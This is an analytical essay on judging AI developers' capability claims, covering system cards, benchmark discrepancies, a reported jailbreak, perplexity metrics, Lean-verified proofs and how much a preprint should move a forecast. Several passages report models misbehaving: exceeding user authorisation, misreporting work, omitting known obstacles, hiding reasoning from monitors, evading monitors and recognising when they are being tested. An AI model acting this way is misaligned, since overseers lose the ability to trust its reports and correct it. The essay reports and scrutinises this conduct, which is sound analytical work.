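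A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's test results and risks, usually at release. It often contains bad news that the launch announcement leaves out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews one such card, in which OpenAI admitted that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so an admission like this is stronger evidence than a favourable claim. But the developer still chose and ran most of the tests, and some tests are becoming harder to interpret. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that can do this may behave differently in ordinary use.

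A test by an outside body is the best of the five, since the body can choose its own tasks and keep the answers from the developer. The developer still controls which version the testers get, and for how long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI's result was good evidence about the version it tested, but the public had only OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

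### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, both an outside tester and OpenAI published results for the o3 preview. OpenAI had invited ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, to test the model before release. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that people find easy and AI systems have found hard. The preview solved 75.7% of them within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI itself reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath.

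OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published its own result two days later, and ARC Prize followed on 22 April.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, low computing | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 88% ("high") | 53% ("medium") |
| FrontierMath | 25% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |

The labels in the first two rows refer to different amounts of compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes OpenAI confirmed. The released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could also take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but did not train the released model directly on it. None of the released versions used as much compute as the preview.

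The high-compute preview of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. In April, Mike Knoop of ARC Prize used the prices of an earlier OpenAI model to estimate that this cost about $34,400 per puzzle, compared with $200 for the cheaper setting. ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at its own "high" setting, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could therefore be anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer were wrong, to 93%, if every one were right. ARC Prize declined to publish a score because the model had tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

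The two FrontierMath results also came from different versions of the test. Epoch AI noted that one used a November 2024 set of 180 problems and the other a February 2025 set of 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

Outsiders also learned late about a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection became public only on the day of the announcement. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but Epoch AI had not verified the 25% score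 when OpenAI announced it. The claim was therefore weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI score, which an independent body had measured.

The December claims were sound evidence that a system with those ARC-AGI scores existed, at a very high price. They were too high by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.5 as predictions of what customers would get in April. But the best FrontierMath score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so a forecaster who treated the preview as a sign of where public systems would be within a year did well.

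An accurate score can still be hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that some FrontierMath problems were unexpectedly simple for AI, and that the public can't see which ones. A hypothetical jump from 30% to 60% could mean that a new model reasons far better, or only slightly better if earlier models had already solved the easy problems. The author could only wait for the release and try a few problems.

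### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos claims arrived in nearly the reverse order, with the leak first and outside tests last. A faulty setting in Anthropic's publishing system had left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, and *Fortune* reported on them. Drafts among them described a model larger than Anthropic's Opus line, with "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and "far ahead of any other AI model" in cyber capabilities.

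When Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, a spokesperson called it "a step change". This added little evidence of how good the model was, because it repeated a claim from the company's own drafts. In April, Anthropic published its own account of Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access.

METR evaluated an early version of Mythos in March and published the result in May. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be 17 hours or 50. The result confirms that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6 at long tasks, but can't show whether the improvement was a step change.

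AISI's evidence bears on the cybersecurity claim. Transformer reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model on individual cyber tasks, and that it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. It seemed nearly as capable as Mythos at carrying out an attack. So Mythos was among the strongest models, but OpenAI had a comparable one within weeks of the leak.

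The drafts claimed only that Mythos was ahead in March, before GPT-5.5 was out. They also predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, and the arrival of a second such model fits that prediction. But a forecaster who took "far ahead" to mean a lasting lead would have been wrong, and the published comparison doesn't show how large the lead was in March.

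Anthropic's drafts also promised a slow rollout that would begin with a few customers. The rollout did happen that way, partly because the White House blocked an expansion of access to Mythos in the spring, according to thezvi's *AI #167*.

### Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with benchmark scores close to the best models'. In *AI #188*, thezvi declined to judge it because outsiders couldn't use it yet. A few weeks later, in *AI #192*, thezvi called it a good model but "not fully frontier". This was one experienced user's opinion, but it suggests the benchmark scores somewhat overstated the model's ability.

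By then Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, again before the public could try it. Carbon was first on Artificial Analysis's index, but only for weeks. In mid-November it scored 60, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 but still above GPT-6 Astra, so the claim that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra held up.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark that tests interactive reasoning, depended heavily on the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9%. Willison notes that this score came from a harness with features designed by OpenAI, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. With the default harness the same model scored 62.7%, and the run cost more. OpenAI also called Astra the world's most intelligent model, but Willison records that Artificial Analysis,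 on the version of its index then in use, gave it the same score as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points less than Claude Fable 5.1.

No one has shown that a developer invented a score in any of these cases. The gaps came from differences in models, budgets, harnesses and problem sets, or from rivals catching up. But these are a handful of famous launches, all from large companies that expected outsiders to test their models eventually.

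### Models that may never come out

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up on a task too early. But it fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in reporting its work, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* described the model as more capable at complex tasks but worse at keeping to limits.

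The admission that the model is too determined to finish its task is more credible than the claim that it is more capable, because OpenAI lost a product launch over it. The capability claim is harder to judge because Jain's quoted remarks contain no benchmark score, and the admission can also make the model sound impressive.

A later release may provide an indirect check. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model (the model before its final rounds of training) for later versions of GPT-6. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, uses it, its scores are weak evidence of what GPT-6.1 could do. They aren't evidence about GPT-6.1's deceptive behavior, which OpenAI planned to remove with further training.

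On 24 November Axios published a much broader claim, based on more than two dozen people who knew of internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) recounts Axios's report that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models were safe to release to the public. According to Business Today, these models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

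Two dozen sources may not be independent. Suppose each source's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and twelve of them work at one company. The combined ratio for those twelve is $1.5^{12}$, or about 130, if each has separately tested the model, but still only about 1.5 if they have all heard about the same internal test. The real figure is probably much closer to 1.5, though agreement between staff at two rival companies is stronger evidence than agreement within one.

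Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither reply included any measure of what the models can do. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says the GPT-6.2 models released that month are distinct from the systems under debate, so testing them can't confirm the report. Inc. Russia concludes that outsiders cannot yet assess the threats the employees described.

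Some parts of the report deserve more trust than others. It was already very likely that developers had unreleased models better than their public ones, so that claim should hardly change a forecast. The claim about hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI has admitted about its released models. OpenAI reported in its system cards that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, was even better at evading monitors in some tests. The best support for the claim that the new models are "far" more capable is mathematical work that outsiders can check without using the models. Apart from that work, "far" has no defined scale, and it is hard to imagine a later test that would prove the claim wrong.

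### Pachocki's training figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave outsiders actual numbers two days before the Axios report. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his essay of 22 November, reports how well the company's base models predict text that they didn't see in training. The measure is log-perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

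where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each value also corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
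| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, so outsiders generally can't repeat the test. With OpenAI's permission, however, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the scores are directly comparable. Microsoft's result makes the scale more credible, but it doesn't confirm the scores of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft didn't test them.

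The trend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to guess, so an average per token can change even if the model is equally good. The test also uses little text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the measurement produces the graph's shape, though thezvi doubts it.

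Even if the numbers are right, a forecaster still needs to know how they relate to performance on tasks, and OpenAI's own graph shows that the relationship is weak. thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, yet FrontierMath scores rose steeply during 2025 alone. The reason, as Pachocki acknowledges, is that teaching models to reason at length makes them much more capable without lowering their perplexity.

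He argues that falling perplexity leads to new capabilities, and cites the mathematical results that appeared once OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. thezvi objects that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the timing doesn't show that lower perplexity caused the results. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers make the related point that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

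Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The figures therefore support a forecast that OpenAI's base models are improving quickly, but they are much less useful for forecasting any particular task. He had been equally open-ended at the launch of GPT-5.5, when he told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). Large gains followed, and he presumably knew about work that made them likely, but he gave no number or date, so almost any progress would have fitted his prediction.

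### Marketing, and when a release can expose it

Developers profit when people believe their models are powerful, or even frightening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of exploiting such fear with Mythos, comparing it to a company that tells customers "We have built a bomb" and then offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, and within weeks it had a model with similar cyber capabilities, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had made up the danger. Critics have also suspected OpenAI of seeking to benefit from its claims. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI published its perplexity figures partly to stay in the news and to set the standard that rivals follow.

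A claim can be good marketing and also true. For a forecaster, what matters is whether the company would have said the same thing about a weaker model. The usual reply to the charge is that it wouldn't dare, because customers would find out when the model came out. That can be put as an inequality. If exaggerating brings a gain $G$, and exposure would cost the company $L$, then exaggeration doesn't pay as long as

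$$q \times L > G$$

where $q$ is the probability that outsiders expose it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model comes out, a 50% chance that the released version is close enough to the announced one to test the claim, and a 70% chance that someone then runs a comparable test. With these made-up numbers, $q$ is 28%, and exposure has to cost more than three and a half times what the exaggeration gains.

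The reply works best for claims like the o3 scores, which were exact numbers on benchmarks that other organisations ran. OpenAI released the model within four months, and the lower results were public within a week of the release. Even then, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained them by saying that the company had optimised the released version for real-world use and speed. If a developer can always point to differences between the tested and released versions, a disappointing result does little to show that the original claim was false.

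GPT-6.1 Astra and the models in the Axios report may never be released. Sometimes a company releases a model but restricts the capability in question. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone but set it to refuse worrying cybersecurity requests from users it hadn't vetted, so most customers can't check how good it is at hacking. Even when a release does expose an exaggerated claim, it can come too late to matter. The Decoder expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to time their strongest releases around their planned stock market listings. A company that exaggerated before selling its shares would keep the money even if customers were disappointed a few months later.

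Outside evaluators are the main check on performance claims about unreleased systems. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Their findings would be most useful to forecasters if the evaluators also published which version they tested, with what harness and at what cost. ARC Prize published the computing budget alongside its o3 scores in December 2024, so readers could see that the higher score came from a setup few customers would pay for.

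## Results that can be checked without access to the system

People outside the company can check some results themselves. Listeners have to decide whether to believe a stranger who claims to be good at factoring numbers, but if the stranger says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, they can check by multiplying. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take years to find, but specialists can check its steps without access to the system that found it.

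When outsiders can check a result themselves, the likelihood ratio depends much less on the developer. If OpenAI publishes a proof, a reader mainly has to estimate how likely a faulty argument is to get past everyone who checks it. With enough competent checkers, that probability is small regardless of the company's incentives.

Reading a proof is slow, and its author's reputation is a poor substitute for doing so. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both top prizes in mathematics, presented a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the field's best-known open problem. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt considered it incorrect or at best far from complete. Atiyah's paper was only five pages long. AI systems can produce far more text than the available experts have time to read, so a computer has to check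 most of the steps.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before, so it doesn't matter if an AI system found the proof by guesswork. According to lecture notes from MIT, the kernel is the only part of Lean that a user has to trust.

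A file that passes can still mislead. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks against three kinds of problem:

1. The proof may have a hole in it. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, or add assumptions of their own as axioms. One command lists every axiom a proof relies on, and a complete proof should need nothing beyond Lean's three standard ones.
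2. The code may interfere with the check. Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles, so a hostile file could compromise the computer that is checking it. The manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately hostile ones. Its remedy is to build the proof in an isolated environment, export it as plain data, and run independent checkers on the export.
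3. The theorem may not mean what it appears to mean.

No program can fully solve the third problem. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function $\zeta(s)$, which takes a complex number $s$ and returns another. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, $\zeta(s) = 0$ only where the real part of $s$ is ½. Someone could write a Lean theorem called "TheRiemannHypothesis" that covers only values of $s$ with a real part above 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about such mislabelling and adds that a user can redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In a discussion on Lean's chat forum, Rute (2025) listed further possibilities, including a bug in an AI-written definition.

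Experts can best ensure that a formal statement matches the intended problem by agreeing on it before anyone has a proof. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, have checked its statements of several famous conjectures. A more obscure problem may have no such statement, in which case someone who knows both Lean and the field has to check a new one. Even a perfect match between the statement and the problem doesn't show that a theorem is new or important.

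### From the Olympiad to 100 unnamed problems

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The model solved five of the six problems and gave no answer to the sixth. Two of its developers told Scientific American that not answering was a step towards solving "hallucination", the tendency of AI models to make things up. OpenAI posted the written solutions, so anyone with the mathematical training could mark them.

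Google announced a gold-level result too, for a version of Gemini that had extra thinking time, solutions to earlier problems and general hints. The post *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* compares these results with the publicly available Grok 4, which scored 11.9%. Outsiders therefore had good evidence that two companies had systems well ahead of Grok 4 on such problems. They also knew how many problems there were and that neither company had chosen them.

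In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, reported that it solved five. Because the model was run on every problem, this gives a success rate of 50%, although ten problems is a small sample. If they were a random draw from problems of that kind, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%.

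OpenAI itself chose the problems for its next large release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published at the start of August, presented what the company called a selection of ten results from an early version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026), in a link post on the paper, took this as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

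OpenAI supplied Lean proofs with the ten results. Lean could confirm the theorems, but not OpenAI's statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid flows can break down, and published a write-up and a Lean proof. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model behind this solution, in training since 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. But OpenAI didn't name the problems or publish the proofs, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*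 reports that mathematicians complained about this.

At that point the claim was like any other developer's announcement, even though it was about mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof made it more believable, and OpenAI presumably expected to have to show the other proofs eventually. But a forecaster couldn't yet treat it as 100 checked results, or even find out whether the problems were hard.

### The 722 manuscripts

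OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, sorted into 372 "result families". It said they came from an evaluation in which it posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

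According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the number of problems attempted, and an estimate of the computing involved, which averaged the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. But OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name.

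Both omissions went against the advice of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI had set up in September at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Its members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that members take no pay from OpenAI and may criticise it publicly. The group said that the October release contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but reportedly did not endorse the findings.

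OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript, and the other two depended on its construction. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts. Manuscripts that build on one another aren't independent evidence. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs.

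Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the 719 remaining manuscripts have a Lean proof. Outsiders depend on human readers to check the rest, and those readers have made little progress so far. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

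The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that came out in November also settles OpenAI's weaker claim that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because the full hypothesis implies it. That proof doesn't show whether OpenAI's own argument is valid.

### Why 722 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

The 18% obtained by dividing 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems is not the share of open problems the model can solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family of manuscripts can contain a main result along with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. A problem with three alternative proofs could therefore add three to the numerator and only one to the denominator.

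Counting families instead gives 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%. This is better, but OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so estimating the true success rate also requires knowing how strict it was. If the model correctly solved 1,200 of the problems, a 30% success rate, and OpenAI judged 31% of the solutions significant, it would have published 372 families. It would also have published 372 if the model had solved only 400, a 10% success rate, and OpenAI had judged 93% of the solutions significant.

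Other differences lower the estimate. Some families report progress on a problem without solving it, and some of the unformalised proofs are probably wrong. A cautious count of only the main results with a Lean proof would give about 156, or 4% of the problems posed, if each family has one main result. This is a rough lower bound, and it still assumes that the formal statements match the problems.

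Even if the rate for these 4,000 problems were exact, a forecaster couldn't apply it to open problems in general without knowing how OpenAI compiled the list. Questions that specialists had left alone for lack of interest would be much easier than questions they had tried hard to answer.

The three-hour figure has the same weakness, since it is an average over results rather than attempts. If the failures took as long as the successes, 4,000 attempts would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. That is still very few hours for research mathematics, but it is about ten times the advertised figure.

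### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof itself, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) points out that the announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

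A company could hardly have had a stronger reason to exaggerate, but this mattered little to the proof's validity, because outsiders had the whole argument. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced a day later that they had "full confidence" in it. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks:

- The theorem is Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
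- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy that no malicious code could affect. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

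Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate record of checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

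The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt about this proof. Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, not only know that it is correct. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that there was still no complete human explanation. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft guide to the methods.

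It isn't clear whether Alpöge used an unreleased system for his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His announcement didn't specify the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. Many readers will assume it was the unreleased version that Anthropic had credited in August with a smaller advance on the same problem, or a successor.

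The proof arrived much earlier than people had expected. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that humans and AI together might prove it by 2050. The proof is a reason for anyone who gave a low probability to a proof with AI help in 2026 to revise the views behind that estimate. Checking the Lean code can't establish whether an AI system proved the hypothesis, which is a separate forecasting question.

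### What a correct proof leaves open

A correct proof shows that some process produced it, which in this case included Claude, an unknown amount of computing, and Alpöge, a number theorist who had dreamed of solving the problem since he was a student. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he found a chain of transformations to replace a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the same note, Claude came up with the chain itself.

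Suppose one forecaster thinks Claude did most of the work and any good number theorist could have guided it, while another thinks the proof depended on Alpöge's ideas. Both expect the same Lean files, so the files have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two views. Evidence about how much Alpöge contributed has to come from his own account, where his employer's interests matter again.

The other major results leave different gaps:

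| Result | Human share | Cost | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, August | People prepared the manuscripts with the model | Roughly $2,000 at public token prices | Not disclosed |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unclear | Reportedly over 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Not disclosed |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Mostly one prompt each, but OpenAI withheld the prompts | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | About 4,000 problems posed |
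| Riemann hypothesis, November | An expert guided the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Although the Riemann proof is the greater achievement, the October release is the most useful of these for forecasting because it suggests that the model can get results in many fields with little help and at modest cost. Publishing the prompts would make that evidence much stronger, since a prompt can give away half the solution.

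A proof, like a benchmark score, reveals little about how the developer built the system that produced it. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems. According to Scientific American, the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for AI. If a computer can check the answers, a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. For a business plan or a medical diagnosis, identifying a good attempt may take most of the effort. These proofs are therefore strong evidence about tasks a computer can check, such as verifying that software meets a formal specification, and much weaker evidence about other work.

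Alpöge's experience shows how large the difference can be. He also asked Claude to write up the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which no checker can verify. Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable "slop" and decided not to post.

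## How much an unimplemented preprint should move a forecast

The method in an unimplemented preprint must meet several conditions before it changes what a frontier model can do, and rerunning the preprint's experiments settles only the first. A forecaster can assign a probability to each condition and multiply the probabilities. With plausible numbers, the forecast moves by about one percentage point, although a few preprints justify a much larger change.

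### From a paper to a capability

Suppose a preprint describes a training method that would help AI systems do some task, and a forecaster wants the probability that a system will do the task by a certain date. Five conditions lie between the paper and the capability:

1. The result is real. The reported gain didn't come from a bug, a lucky run or a badly tuned comparison.
2. It transfers, so the gain reappears in other people's code, data and tasks.
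3. It scales up, so the gain survives in much larger models and training runs.
4. A developer adopts the method in a large system before the date.
5. The method changes the capability in question, and not only something else, such as the cost of training.

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first four, the chance of adoption is

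$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.06$$

The fifth condition needs two numbers. Say the capability has a 20% chance of arriving by the date without the method and a 40% chance with it. The new forecast is the weighted average:

$$0.06 \times 0.40 + 0.94 \times 0.20 = 0.212$$

The preprint raises the forecast from 20% to 21.2%. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.269, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.08. The hypothetical company announcement in an earlier example had a ratio of 3.

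The rise is the chance of adoption multiplied by the difference the method would make, so halving any one of these numbers halves the rise. They differ in how much room they have to grow:

| Condition | Assumed probability | Forecast if this condition alone were certain | Forecast once this and all earlier conditions are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is real | 0.8 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| It transfers | 0.3 | 24.0% | 25.0% |
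| It scales up | 0.5 | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| A developer adopts it in time | 0.5 | 22.4% | 40.0% |

Transfer matters most of these four because it has the lowest probability, 0.3, which is only a placeholder for a measured transfer rate. The size of the effect can matter even more. If adoption made the capability certain, the forecast would be 24.8%. Forecasters should keep following a method after reading the paper because later news can move the forecast much more. In the last column, confirming the original result adds only 0.3 points, while news that a developer has adopted a method already known to scale adds ten points.

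The jump from 20% to 40% is larger than an ordinary efficiency method warrants. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much various changes reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes whose benefit stayed constant with scale reduced it by less than 1.5-fold. Frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, so a 1.5-fold reduction equals about three months of that growth. If a forecaster's probability for the capability rises by two points with each extra month, three extra months raise it from 20% to 26%. This conversion assumes that training compute is what limits the capability.

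### Authors, tested scale and code

A forecaster can adjust the factors based on who wrote the preprint. If other people have reproduced the group's earlier results, the new one is more likely to be real. Authors who work for a frontier developer have a better chance of getting their method into a large model, so their employment mainly affects the adoption factor. But their employer may have let them publish because it didn't want the method. Fame alone is a poor reason to raise the scaling factor, because it doesn't make a small experiment better evidence that the method will work at scale.

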